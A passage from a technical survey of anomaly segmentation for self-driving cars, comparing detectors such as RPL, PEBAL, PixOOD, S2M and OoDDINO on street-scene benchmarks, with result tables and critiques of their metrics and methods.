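4. A soft-edged blend restores the original picture around the object but keeps nearby details such as its shadow.

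The generator adapts the lighting to the scene and usually gives the object a plausible size. The POC team retrained RPL with its original code and default settings, changing only the outliers. One version used pasted COCO objects, another used inpainted objects of the same classes, and a third used inpainted objects from 25 classes that might appear on a street, such as wild animals and rubbish bags. Each table cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent.

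| Test set | Pasted COCO objects | Inpainted, COCO classes | Inpainted, street classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 89.6 / 1.2 | 95.1 / 0.5 | 94.4 / 0.7 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 58.4 / 3.2 | 69.2 / 1.6 | 74.2 / 2.7 |
| Anomaly track | 78.3 / 18.1 | 68.0 / 46.8 | 78.2 / 26.9 |
| Obstacle track | 94.3 / 0.3 | 92.3 / 0.9 | 93.6 / 0.9 |
| RoadAnomaly | 59.2 / 27.1 | 64.2 / 21.4 | 69.4 / 21.7 |

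Inpainting the same classes raised AP on Lost & Found by 11 points. Retraining Mask2Anomaly and RbA, two detectors that classify whole masks, also raised their AP there by about eight points each. All three detectors lost AP on the anomaly track.

The team suggests that the strong context shift on the anomaly track limits the benefit of realistic outliers. This can't be the full explanation, because RoadAnomaly also consists of web photographs and RPL's results improved there. The anomaly-track figures probably come from the ten public validation images, so a few difficult scenes could cause such a drop. The choice of objects also matters. Using the 25 street classes brings AP back to 78%, and these classes did better than the longer COCO list on the three sets of real photographs with large gains or losses.

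Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, still pasted objects into street scenes but tried to make the pasting less visible. Stable Diffusion generates an object, a second network cuts it out, and a third places it in the scene and adjusts its size and lighting. Of their 44,500 training objects, 25,051 are generated and the rest come from COCO.

Xia and colleagues first retrained RPL on their synthetic outliers, then changed its score and loss. The new score is the free energy plus the entropy. The new loss converts the free energy into an outlier probability, with a free energy of zero corresponding to 50%. Unlike RPL's own energy loss, it penalises mistakes on both outlier and inlier pixels. They also built ComsAmy, a test set for difficult weather.

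| Test set | Ordinary pasting | Generated and adjusted outliers | New score and loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 66.7 / 3.7 | 71.0 / 1.7 | 77.9 / 1.1 |
| RoadAnomaly | 67.7 / 25.7 | 67.7 / 24.8 | 74.2 / 16.7 |
| ComsAmy | 59.4 / 50.7 | 63.9 / 43.0 | 66.1 / 38.8 |

The outliers alone raise AP by four points on Lost & Found and on ComsAmy, but not on RoadAnomaly. The new score and loss add about seven points on both Lost & Found and RoadAnomaly, so the training objective matters at least as much as the realism of the objects. Using only a quarter of the objects lowered the full method's AP on RoadAnomaly from 74.2% to 65.7%. The number of outliers seems to matter more here than for PEBAL on Fishyscapes, although Xia and colleagues give only one figure for each setting.

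On the hidden test sets, the full method's only large gain over RPL with CoroCL was on Lost & Found, where the streets look most like Cityscapes and AP rose from 55.4% to 71.4%. AP rose from 83.5% to 84.1% on the anomaly track and fell from 85.9% to 84.5% on the obstacle track. Better outliers do not seem to solve the problem of unfamiliar surroundings.

Researchers have since applied the idea to detectors that draw boxes around objects. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses ChatGPT to list things that would be unusual in a street and Stable Diffusion to paint them onto free road or over existing objects such as cars. Painting over known objects puts outliers where a car would normally be. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) accepts that stand-in outliers differ from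 real ones and models the mismatch as uncertainty to try to reduce false alarms.

### Do detectors learn the paste edges?

A pasted object has a sharp outline, the wrong lighting and often an odd size or position. Xia and colleagues argue that a detector may learn these unnatural features and then miss real objects, which lack them. *Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition* (Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues, 2021) repeats that pasting is meant to teach the network where outliers end. However, the network may learn the border of the patch instead of what lies inside it.

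The gains on Lost & Found support this worry. Its images show objects that were physically on the road, and AP on the dataset rose with more realistic outliers in all four retraining tests, three with POC and one by Xia and colleagues.

But a detector that relied mainly on paste edges would hardly find real objects, and PEBAL's training more than tripled AP on the real objects in Lost & Found. The POC results on Static, where the test objects are pasted in, are stronger evidence against such reliance. If RPL had learned to look for pasting, the version trained on pasted objects should do best there. It reached 89.6%, while the version trained on inpainted objects reached 95.1%. The same was true of RbA, at 72.2% and 77.6%. The version of RPL trained on pasted objects also reached 88.4% on objects that the POC team had inpainted into Cityscapes test images, almost the same as on Static.

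However, Fishyscapes blends its objects more carefully than the usual training images do, so Static may not contain the same edges. Inpainting also leaves its own traces, so POC inpaints cars and people into its test images too. A detector that flagged everything synthetic would then make many false alarms.

Paste edges probably reduce accuracy on real objects somewhat, but they are probably not the main cue these detectors use. Neither group isolated the effect of the edges, because inpainting and harmonising also change the objects, their positions and the lighting. A cleaner test would put the same objects in the same places, once with raw edges and once without.

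### Rain, snow and night

ComsAmy contains 468 web images, 250 in clear weather and 218 in conditions such as rain, fog, snow, sandstorms and darkness, with 48 types of anomaly. Xia and colleagues report these results, again with AP first and FPR95 second.

| Detector | Clear weather | Adverse weather |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 32.9 / 68.3 | 19.3 / 83.1 |
| PEBAL | 40.4 / 55.4 | 21.3 / 84.2 |
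| RPL | 65.4 / 43.6 | 49.7 / 61.4 |
| RPL with the new outliers, score and loss | 72.5 / 32.9 | 54.7 / 47.3 |

In adverse weather, PEBAL is hardly better than maximum softmax. RPL keeps a clear advantage, but at a threshold that catches 95% of outlier pixels, it also flags 61% of inlier pixels. When Xia and colleagues averaged the results of RPL and Mask2Anomaly for each condition, sandstorms, blizzards and rain did the most harm, while night, frost and fog did limited harm.

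The two halves of ComsAmy show different objects in different landscapes, so weather may not account for the whole gap. POC held the objects constant by inpainting the same 25 classes into test images from Cityscapes, IDD (Indian roads) and ACDC (fog, night, rain and snow). RPL trained on pasted objects had an AP of 88.4% on Cityscapes, 78.7% on IDD and 65.4% on ACDC.

The team also plotted the anomaly scores and found that outlier pixels scored high in every dataset, but inlier pixels' scores rose as the surroundings became less familiar. In one night scene, Mask2Anomaly gave the sky a particularly high score. Context shift thus harms detection mainly by causing false alarms, and a threshold chosen on Cityscapes would flag far more of an ACDC image than of a Cityscapes image.

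Training on inpainted COCO classes raised RPL's AP on the ACDC images from 65.4% to 81.2%. This may be partly because the same generator made the training and test objects.

POC concludes that a fair test should have no context shift, because developers will deploy cars only in areas that their training data covers well. This is reasonable for a change of location, such as from Germany to a desert. It is less convincing for weather and lighting, because the cities in the training images also get rain and darkness, and Cityscapes avoids heavy rain and snow.

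### Outliers made from the street images themselves

NFlowJS, developed by the same group as DenseHybrid, needs no second dataset. The survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) describes how it trains a normalising flow together with the segmentation network. A normalising flow is a generator that can also compute how likely an image is. One part of the flow's objective makes street images likely, and an opposing part pushes it to generate patches where the segmentation network's predictions are uncertain. The resulting patches lie at the edge of the training data.

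Some of these patches contain parts that look like ordinary street. Forcing the network to be uncertain about them would also make it uncertain about real road and buildings. NFlowJS therefore uses a milder penalty, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution. This divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, whereas Meta-OoD's loss grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. NFlowJS uses the flow only during training, so the flow adds no computing time in the car.

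Liu and colleagues list results on hidden test data for NFlowJS, DenseHybrid and RPL, all with extra street images from Vistas and WildDash 2. Their AP is similar on the obstacle track (85.6%, 87.1% and 88.6%) but differs widely on the anomaly track (56.9%, 78.0% and 90.8%). The generated patches used by NFlowJS seem good enough for small things on a road but not for the large animals and vehicles of the anomaly track, although the methods also differ in their losses and networks.

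*Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (2023) combines such a flow with DenseHybrid's score on a small, fast network. The combination outperformed other methods that use synthetic outliers, but its performance dropped with real outliers from another dataset. The paper attributes this drop to the network's limited capacity.

### Detectors that train on no outliers

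GMMSeg instead models only the known classes, using a mixture of Gaussian distributions for the features of each class. Its AP on the hidden Lost & Found images is 55.6%, slightly above RPL's 54.0%, but on RoadAnomaly it is 34.4%, less than half of RPL's 71.6%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains nothing and relies on CLIP, an existing network that matches images with text.

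PixOOD is a more recent detector of this kind, and de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, made it fast enough for a vehicle. PixOOD starts from DINOv2, a large vision network trained on unlabelled images, whose weights stay frozen. DINOv2 divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of features for each. For every patch and known class, PixOOD then computes a logit with a small trained network and measures the distance to the nearest of 1,000 typical examples of that class.

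From these two numbers, PixOOD computes how much better the patch fits the class than it fits a reference distribution for outliers. It then finds the share of the class's training patches that fit no better than this one. If the highest share for any class is 2%, the anomaly score is 0.98. Unlike a free energy of −6, the score therefore has a fixed meaning on the training data, but unfamiliar surroundings can still shift it.

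The original program did this last step on the main processor, which took most of the time. Because the score depends on only two numbers per class, de Martino and colleagues computed it in advance on a 200-by-200 grid and interpolated on the graphics card. Together with a smaller version of DINOv2 and optimised code, this brought the speed to 182 images per second on a desktop graphics card and 75 on an embedded computer.

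On LostAndFound, scored only on the road, this version has an AP of 87.5% and an FPR95 of 1.8%. PEBAL has a lower AP, 78.3%, but a better FPR95, 0.8%. The accuracy figure is for full-size images, but the speeds are for images 640 pixels wide, which have about a tenth as many pixels.

When de Martino and colleagues scored the whole image instead of just the road, AP fell to 0.2% and FPR95 rose to 70.5%. The labels may account for some of this change, because LostAndFound labels only the obstacles and the free space, so a real unknown object beside the road counts as a false alarm. But such objects can't fill 70% of the image, so most of the false alarms must lie on ordinary surroundings. De Martino and colleagues conclude that the standard benchmarks are too optimistic because they score only the road. LostAndFound and the obstacle track do score only the road, but Fishyscapes and the anomaly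 track score most of the image.

They also tested PixOOD on railways, after retraining it on ordinary railway images. The test set, OSDaR-AR, has 1,800 frames of real tracks with obstacles, such as a cow, added by augmented reality, and the evaluation includes every pixel. The best version, with the newer DINOv3 network and images 1,792 pixels wide, reached an AP of 56.8% and an FPR95 of 29.8%. At 640 pixels, its AP was only 10.6%, while the DINOv2 version still reached 39.5%. DINOv3 uses larger patches, so a small obstacle covers fewer of them. The DINOv2 setting is the one that runs at 75 images per second on the embedded computer, and it wrongly flags 37% of the inlier pixels at 95% recall.

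## 2021 to 2025: From score map to object mask: thresholds, broken masks and extra background

A car needs the outline of an unknown object to steer around it. PEBAL and RPL only give each pixel an anomaly score, so someone has to choose a threshold to turn the scores into an outline. A high AP does not guarantee that any threshold will give a good outline.

### A good ranking and a bad mask

The invented scores below cover 35 pixels of a road. The twelve in bold belong to an overturned trailer. Column D runs through its wheel, which gets low scores because it looks like a car wheel. The road next to the trailer is in shadow and gets slightly raised scores.

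| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | **8** | **7** | **4** | **8** | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | **9** | **8** | **3** | **9** | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | **8** | **7** | **4** | **8** | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

| Lowest score flagged | Trailer pixels | Road pixels | IoU | Shape of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 0.58 | two pieces |
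| 7 | 9 | 0 | 0.75 | two pieces |
| 5 | 9 | 3 | 0.60 | two halves joined through the shadow |
| 4 | 11 | 6 | 0.61 | one piece with a hole |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | whole trailer plus road |

The AP of this map is 91%, yet no threshold selects the whole trailer without including some road. The mask with the best IoU is in two pieces and requires a threshold above 5 and no higher than 7. If every score rose by 3, as on the gravel track in the first section, no threshold in that range would produce this mask.

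### Component scores of PEBAL and RPL

The SegmentMeIfYouCan leaderboard shows how much this happens on real images. The table combines figures from Liu, Xiao and colleagues with figures from *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025). A November 2023 screenshot of the leaderboard in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) has the same RPL values for the anomaly track. Each cell gives the result for the anomaly track, then the obstacle track, in percent.

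| Detector | AP | sIoU | PPV | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | 56.4 / 71.3 | 34.7 / 44.3 | 17.8 / 41.8 | 10.0 / 37.6 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 / 85.1 | 49.2 / 47.9 | 39.5 / 62.6 | 28.7 / 48.5 |
| DenseHybrid, extra street images | 78.0 / 87.1 | 54.2 / 45.7 | 24.1 / 50.1 | 31.1 / 50.7 |
| PEBAL | 49.1 / 5.0 | 38.9 / 29.9 | 27.2 / 7.6 | 14.5 / 5.5 |
| RPL with CoroCL | 83.5 / 85.9 | 49.8 / 52.6 | 30.0 / 56.7 | 30.2 / 56.7 |

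The component F1 of the two oldest methods is a few points lower here than in the benchmark paper, so these figures are best compared only with each other. The RPL paper also reports an "F1*", but that is the best pixel F1 over all thresholds, so it can't be used as a component score.

RPL's AP is nearly the same on both tracks, but its component F1 is almost twice as high on the obstacle track. On the anomaly track, its average predicted region is 70% background, while true objects have a mean sIoU of about 50%. Oversized masks and false regions that touch no object both lower the PPV, so the 70% figure does not show how far RPL's masks extend beyond real objects. DenseHybrid has a slightly higher component F1 than RPL on this track, although its AP is five points lower.

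On the obstacle track, PEBAL has an AP of 5% but an sIoU of 29.9%. It covers part of many obstacles but flags so much road that the average predicted region is over 92% background.

### Unfamiliar backgrounds

Unfamiliar surroundings have the best evidence of the likely causes of bad masks. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ISSU, a driving benchmark with its own training images, for two versions of PEBAL, one trained on those images and the other on Cityscapes. On the still images of the obstacle set, FPR95 was 1.9% with ISSU training and 40.8% with Cityscapes training. On the still images of the anomaly set, it was 4.4% and 64.9%, respectively.

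As on StreetHazards, the false alarms also make the segmentation of known classes less accurate. With ISSU training, mean IoU for the known classes on those anomaly images fell from 72.9% before anomaly detection to 67.8% when every pixel above the 95% recall threshold counted as unknown. With Cityscapes training, it fell from 57.5% to 34.2%.

*ATTA* (2023) lists how RoadAnomaly differs from Cityscapes: it has village and mountain roads, rain, snow, fog, darkness, and cameras placed beside the road instead of facing along it. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows score maps in which ordinary sky, trees and road surface receive high anomaly scores because their colour or texture is unusual. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) shows similar errors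 in a method that trains on no outliers. Its raw predictions include misplaced road edges, small specks, manhole covers and the bonnet of the camera car.

### Pixels scored one at a time

Liu, Xiao and colleagues blame fragmented masks on methods that score each pixel separately and ignore which pixels belong to the same object. The training losses fit this description, since RPL's energy loss adds up single pixels and PEBAL's smoothness term has a tiny weight. But the networks compute each pixel's score from a wide area around it, so neighbouring scores are related even if the loss treats them separately. There is no experiment in which only this part of the loss is changed and the fragments are counted.

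Delić and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Their detector, SAFe, estimates separately for each location how typical its features are of the known classes. They then use SAM3, a recent version of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), to divide the photograph into segments, and replace the scores in each segment with their average. Next, they prompt SAM3 with "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and set the scores in the regions it finds to the lowest value in the image. They also apply both steps to PixOOD. The table cells give AP, then FPR95.

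| Detector | Step | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | original scores | 66.4 / 27.9 | 40.6 / 8.9 |
| PixOOD | averaged within segments | 72.3 / 25.1 | 66.5 / 13.0 |
| PixOOD | averaged, known background suppressed | 77.8 / 14.9 | 73.1 / 5.2 |
| SAFe | original scores | 89.7 / 7.6 | 60.4 / 2.5 |
| SAFe | averaged within segments | 92.7 / 7.7 | 77.2 / 6.7 |
| SAFe | averaged, known background suppressed | 93.7 / 5.8 | 81.3 / 11.0 |

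Averaging raises the two detectors' AP by 26 and 17 points on the small obstacles of Lost & Found, so uneven or badly placed scores had lowered it a lot. Averaging also raises FPR95 on that set. Delić and colleagues explain that it can spread a few high scores over a whole segment of ordinary background. Suppressing the known background reverses much of this increase for PixOOD, but raises FPR95 further for SAFe. That would happen if SAM3 included some small obstacles in its "road" mask, because their pixels would then get the lowest score in the image.

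The test did not include PEBAL or RPL. It also can't separate inconsistent scores from blurred outlines, because a SAM3 segment fixes both.

### Coarse features, familiar parts and blurred edges

SAFe computes one score per block of 16 by 16 pixels. An average LostAndFound obstacle covers about 1,700 pixels and is roughly 41 pixels wide, or two and a half blocks. Most of the blocks that touch it therefore also contain road. This may explain why segments help more on small obstacles, but that is an inference, as is the effect of SynBoost's low working resolution. RPL's head receives some finer features, which should limit the effect of coarse resolution.

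Zheng and colleagues attribute incomplete masks to parts that resemble known classes. Their example is a damaged tyre that RbA flags only in part. This can also happen in PEBAL and RPL, because free energy can never exceed minus the largest logit, so a single large logit is enough to make a pixel look normal. If a pixel on the wheel of an unknown trailer gets a logit of 10 for "car", its free energy is −10 or lower, no matter how strange the rest of the trailer looks. The evidence consists of selected pictures, so it is unknown how many holes in real masks have this cause.

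PEBAL and RPL also smooth their score maps, which can move an outline. Suppose the road scores −8, the object scores 0, and the border between them is straight. After Gaussian smoothing, a threshold of −4 still puts the outline on the border. A threshold of −6.7 moves it outward by one standard deviation of the blur, adding a strip of road around the object, while −1.3 moves it inward by the same distance. Smoothing also fills small holes, so it may reduce fragmentation while it blurs edges. These shifts are calculated from a simplified example, and nobody has measured the net effect on either detector's masks.

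### S2M: from scores to boxes to masks

*Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023; published at CVPR 2024) keeps the scores unchanged and replaces the threshold. Its method, S2M (score to mask), uses the score map only to find roughly where an object is. SAM, which can segment whatever lies at a given point or in a given box, then produces the outline.

1. RPL, with its weights frozen, computes a score map.
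2. An object detector called Faster R-CNN reads the score map and draws boxes around likely unknown objects.
3. SAM receives the photograph and the boxes, and outlines the object in each box.
4. The final mask is the union of all these outlines.

Only the box detector needs training. Zhao and colleagues paste COCO objects into Cityscapes scenes, compute RPL's scores for the resulting images, and train the detector to predict the smallest box around each object. They randomly vary the scores by 1% during training to make the detector less sensitive to noise. Training takes about ten hours on one graphics card.

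They chose boxes over points because a high-scoring point may lie near the edge of an object, or on the road, and SAM may then outline the wrong thing. A box also works when the score map has holes, since it only has to enclose the object. They support this choice with example images. *UGainS* (2023) uses points instead.

### Results at each dataset's best threshold

Zhao and colleagues tried 100 thresholds for each older detector, evenly spaced between the lowest and highest scores on a dataset, and kept the one with the best IoU. Even with that threshold, the PEBAL and RPL masks in their selected images have missing pieces and specks outside the object. S2M uses all its boxes, without a threshold.

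The table gives IoU, then mean F1, on validation images. According to the formula in the supplement to *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object*, mean F1 is the pixel F1 averaged over the 100 thresholds. It is easy to confuse with the benchmark's component F1, which is a different measure. For S2M, the thresholds apply to the confidence of the boxes.

| Detector | Fishyscapes Static | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | RoadAnomaly |
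|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | 32.8 / 25.7 | 18.4 / 10.9 | 42.0 / 39.5 | 14.0 / 9.0 | 27.2 / 29.3 |
| DenseHybrid | 23.5 / 11.2 | 15.4 / 3.8 | 35.8 / 29.4 | 20.0 / 3.4 | 26.2 / 21.3 |
| PEBAL | 26.9 / 13.3 | 6.4 / 2.6 | 42.4 / 35.1 | 6.7 / 1.1 | 33.8 / 23.9 |
| PEBAL with S2M | – | – | 54.5 / 37.0 | 40.8 / 27.1 | 36.2 / 33.3 |
| RPL | 36.5 / 13.2 | 15.8 / 3.9 | 68.8 / 31.6 | 28.7 / 5.7 | 51.0 / 24.6 |
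| RPL with S2M | 70.0 / 70.2 | 30.5 / 35.3 | 77.5 / 60.4 | 67.6 / 65.0 | 58.5 / 61.7 |
| RPL scored by entropy | 14.7 / 14.6 | 3.6 / 3.8 | 47.0 / 41.0 | 1.5 / 1.4 | 26.2 / 25.1 |
| The same with S2M | 72.2 / 73.8 | 33.2 / 34.9 | 55.7 / 50.8 | 42.2 / 8.3 | 30.9 / 31.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 11.6 / 10.6 | 1.6 / 1.3 | 81.3 / 53.4 | 42.4 / 11.9 | 56.7 / 32.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly with S2M | 62.3 / 62.9 | 27.9 / 30.9 | 83.9 / 72.7 | 60.6 / 61.5 | 53.4 / 52.6 |
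| RbA | 8.1 / 6.0 | 1.5 / 0.9 | 70.3 / 39.1 | 23.2 / 4.2 | 55.0 / 24.3 |
| RbA with S2M | 57.2 / 56.7 | 27.3 / 29.1 | 76.2 / 41.5 | 52.1 / 48.4 | 55.4 / 51.3 |

The S2M paper claims average gains of about 20% in IoU and 40% in mean F1 over the state of the art. These are percentage points, and they match S2M's average leads over RPL of 20.7 and 42.7 points. S2M's mean F1 is 35.6 points higher than that of SynBoost, the best older method on that metric.

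The IoU gains vary widely. They are large on the obstacle track and on Static but smaller on RoadAnomaly, where RPL gains 7.5 points, PEBAL 2.4 and RbA 0.4, while Mask2Anomaly loses 3.3. On Lost & Found, the best version still reaches only 33%.

### How narrow is the range of good thresholds?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that RPL works well only in a narrow range of thresholds. On the anomaly track's validation images, its best IoU is 68.8%, but its average IoU over all 100 thresholds is 22.3%. Its IoU exceeds 50% only in a limited range of thresholds.

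The finding is real, but the averages exaggerate it because they depend on the highest and lowest scores in the dataset. RPL's scores on the pasted training images mostly lie between −20 and 10. If a single pixel scored 100, the range would be four times as wide and the useful thresholds would fill a quarter of their former share, although every possible mask would stay the same. The averages also do not measure whether the good range stays in place from one scene to the next, which is what matters for a car.

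S2M also has an advantage in this comparison because it gives every pixel in a mask the confidence of its box and every other pixel a score of zero. If a box has a confidence of 0.95, its mask is the same at every threshold below 0.95. Mean F1 is therefore higher for confident boxes, while a score map that changes gradually from road to object gets a low mean F1 even if one threshold produces an excellent mask.

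Some of RPL's IoU figures are also inconsistent with its AP. If IoU never exceeds 28.7%, precision at recall R can be at most 1/(4.49 − 1/R), or 1 where that formula gives more. The area under this curve is 57%, which is therefore the highest possible AP. Yet the same paper lists an AP of 96.9% for RPL on the obstacle track's validation images. On Lost & Found, an IoU of at most 15.8% allows an AP of at most 34%, but RPL's reported AP is 70.6%.

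The two measures must therefore use different pixels or thresholds, or average over images differently. The IoU may count areas off the road, which the obstacle track excludes from its AP, or the 100 thresholds may be too far apart to include the best one. In either case, RPL can probably produce better masks than the table suggests, and some of S2M's lead on small obstacles may come from how Zhao and colleagues computed the IoU.

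### Is S2M free of thresholds?

S2M doesn't need a threshold on the anomaly score, but someone still has to choose which of its boxes to keep, based on their confidence. Faster R-CNN detectors normally discard boxes below a minimum confidence, and the paper doesn't give this cutoff. On the anomaly track, S2M has an IoU of 77.5% when it uses all the boxes but averages 54.3% over the 100 possible cutoffs. On the obstacle track, the figures are 67.6% and 58.1%. Keeping all the boxes is a sensible default and works well on these images, so choosing a cutoff for S2M is easier than choosing a threshold on the anomaly score.

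S2M also fails when its detector draws no box around an object. The object is then missing from the mask, and lowering the threshold on the anomaly score cannot bring it back. Zhao and colleagues show two such cases, with tiny and partly transparent objects. Thresholding RPL's scores would not have saved these objects either, since the best IoU was 0.03% in one case and 0.01% in the other. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the detector misses objects that RPL had scored well.

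False alarms look less worrying. S2M's detector drew no boxes on the Cityscapes validation images, where RPL still flags some pixels at a threshold of zero, but these images are as easy a test for S2M as they were for RPL.

The box detector must also match the score map. When Zhao and colleagues applied a detector trained on PEBAL's scores to RPL's, they first had to multiply RPL's scores by 20. The IoU was then 73.9% on the anomaly track, close to the result with retraining, but 29.4% on the obstacle track, hardly better than the 28.7% of RPL alone. They conclude that the detector can work without retraining, but the obstacle track result suggests that it does not for small obstacles.

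### How much comes from Segment Anything

SAM adds knowledge of object outlines that PEBAL and RPL lack, so replacing the threshold explains only part of S2M's gains. A test with FastSAM, a faster substitute, shows how much the choice of segmenter matters. All S2M versions in this table use a box detector trained with 2% noise, and the figures are IoU in percent.

| Method | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
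|---|---|---|
| RPL at its best threshold | 68.8 | 28.7 |
| S2M with SAM | 83.4 | 60.6 |
| S2M with FastSAM, larger version | 81.1 | 24.1 |
| S2M with FastSAM, smaller version | 63.4 | 27.5 |

The whole gain on the obstacle track disappears with either version of FastSAM. Zhao and colleagues found that SAM handles inaccurate boxes better than FastSAM does. The size of SAM hardly matters, as the largest version raises IoU over the smallest by 0.9 points on Static and 0.03 on Lost & Found.

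There is no comparison with SAM prompted by boxes drawn around the connected regions of RPL's thresholded map. Such a comparison would show how much the learned box detector adds.

The noise test shows roughly how uncertain the figures are. Raising the noise from 1% to 2% increased IoU on the anomaly track from 77.5% to 83.4% but lowered it on the obstacle track from 67.6% to 60.6%. The two validation sets have only 10 and 30 images, respectively. Zhao and colleagues chose 1% because it did best overall on the same images they used for their reported results.

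S2M adds little computing time, partly because SAM can process the photograph while RPL computes the scores. RPL alone takes 0.217 seconds per image, and RPL with S2M takes 0.276 seconds.

Zheng and colleagues instead retrain part of SAM to take the anomaly map directly as input, along with the position of the road. Added to RPL, their method raises AP from 71.6% to 77.9% on RoadAnomaly and from 70.6% to 74.3% on Lost & Found. Its emphasis on the road suppresses many false alarms elsewhere, but could also cause it to miss an animal about to step onto the road.

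### OoDDINO: different thresholds inside and outside a box

OoDDINO, which Liu, Xiao and colleagues published in 2025, still uses thresholds but varies them. In their example image, a fixed threshold at 50% of the score range keeps the whole object but also a lot of background, while one at 75% removes most of the background and part of the object.

OoDDINO adds a detector based on Grounding DINO, a large pretrained model that draws boxes around objects described in words. Grounding DINO alone is poor at finding unknown objects, so OoDDINO also feeds it the predicted label map, the softmax entropy and the softmax distance from SynBoost. It adds these inputs one after another, with a loss term that penalizes redundant information. RPL stays frozen and supplies the anomaly scores. The rest of OoDDINO trains on the same kind of pasted objects as S2M.

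The boxes divide the image into a part inside and a part outside. In each part, OoDDINO rescales a score s using the average score μ of that part:

rescaled score = 0.3 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(−(s − μ)))

Two small networks then read the rescaled maps and predict one threshold for the inside and one for the outside, separately for every image.

If the average score is −2 inside the boxes and −9 outside, a pixel with a score of −5 is rescaled to 0.32 inside a box and 0.79 outside. The pixel gets a higher value outside because it is compared with low-scoring road. To suppress such pixels, the outside threshold has to be close to 0.8, the highest possible value. Separating objects from background therefore depends mostly on the two predicted thresholds.

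OoDDINO still uses a fixed cutoff in its last step, where it turns the distance between score and threshold into a value between 0 and 1 and flags pixels above 0.5. The paper's formulas for this stage appear to contain errors. The formula for pixels inside a box gives values from 1 to 2 near the threshold. The loss also adds the distance between the two thresholds, so minimizing it would pull them together, although the paper describes this term as keeping them apart. One would need to check the released code to see what the method does.

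### Fewer false regions, but not always better coverage

On the hidden SegmentMeIfYouCan images, OoDDINO raised RPL's component F1 on both tracks.

| Track | Method | AP | FPR95 | sIoU | PPV | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | RPL | 83.4 | 11.7 | 49.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 |
| Anomaly | RPL with OoDDINO | 87.3 | 7.8 | 48.1 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| Obstacle | RPL | 85.9 | 0.6 | 52.6 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
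| Obstacle | RPL with OoDDINO | 94.1 | 0.06 | 67.7 | 81.3 | 86.5 |

On the anomaly track, OoDDINO raises PPV by more than 22 points while sIoU falls slightly, so it removes background but does not cover the real objects better. With RbA as the base detector, sIoU drops from 55.7% to 46.2%. On the obstacle track, both measures improve clearly. Liu, Xiao and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce both fragmented masks and false alarms, but the anomaly track results support only the claim about false alarms. Neither sIoU nor PPV counts fragments directly.

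An ablation separates the effect of the boxes from that of the thresholds. Each table cell lists AP followed by FPR95, and the figures for the two tracks come from their validation images.

| Version | RoadAnomaly | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 71.6 / 17.7 | 88.6 / 7.2 | 96.9 / 0.09 |
| Everything outside Grounding DINO's boxes counts as normal | 63.3 / 28.5 | 75.5 / 21.3 | 77.1 / 15.3 |
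| The same boxes, with predicted thresholds | 76.6 / 12.6 | 89.1 / 6.5 | 97.1 / 0.08 |
| Boxes improved with uncertainty maps | 85.1 / 9.6 | 88.9 / 6.7 | 97.1 / 0.07 |
| Full OoDDINO | 87.1 / 4.8 | 92.1 / 3.8 | 97.7 / 0.05 |

Relying fully on ordinary boxes makes RPL worse because every object without a box is missed. The predicted thresholds fix this, since a pixel outside the boxes can still count as an outlier if its score is high enough. On RoadAnomaly, better boxes help more than better thresholds. Separate thresholds can raise AP because they change the ranking of pixels.

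OoDDINO also helps PEBAL, raising its AP on RoadAnomaly from 45.1% to 71.1% and lowering its FPR95 from 44.6% to 21.4%. Some of these gains may depend on tuning, because Liu, Xiao and colleagues chose the value 0.3 in the rescaling formula using the same RoadAnomaly images. With that value, RPL had an AP of 87.1%, compared with 81.7% for 0.1 and 84.0% for 0.4.

OoDDINO has 660 million parameters, compared with RPL's 168 million, and slows RPL from 4.56 to 3.51 images per second. Liu, Xiao and colleagues consider this fast enough for driving if the system analyses only selected frames. At this rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about four metres between images.

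## 2023 to 2026: Scoring whole masks instead of single pixels

S2M and OoDDINO take the pixel scores of an existing detector and use a second network to improve the mask. Several other groups replaced the segmentation network with one that outputs masks directly. Most built on Mask2Former (2022), which proposes regions and gives each one a single label.

### One label per mask

Mask2Former works with a fixed number of queries, which are lists of numbers that the network refines using the image's features. Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, use 100 of them. Each query i ends up with two outputs. One is a list of class probabilities p(i, c), covering the known classes and an extra label, "no object". The other is a soft mask m(i, x), which gives every pixel x a value between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs to the query's region. To label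 a pixel, the network adds up the support for each known class,

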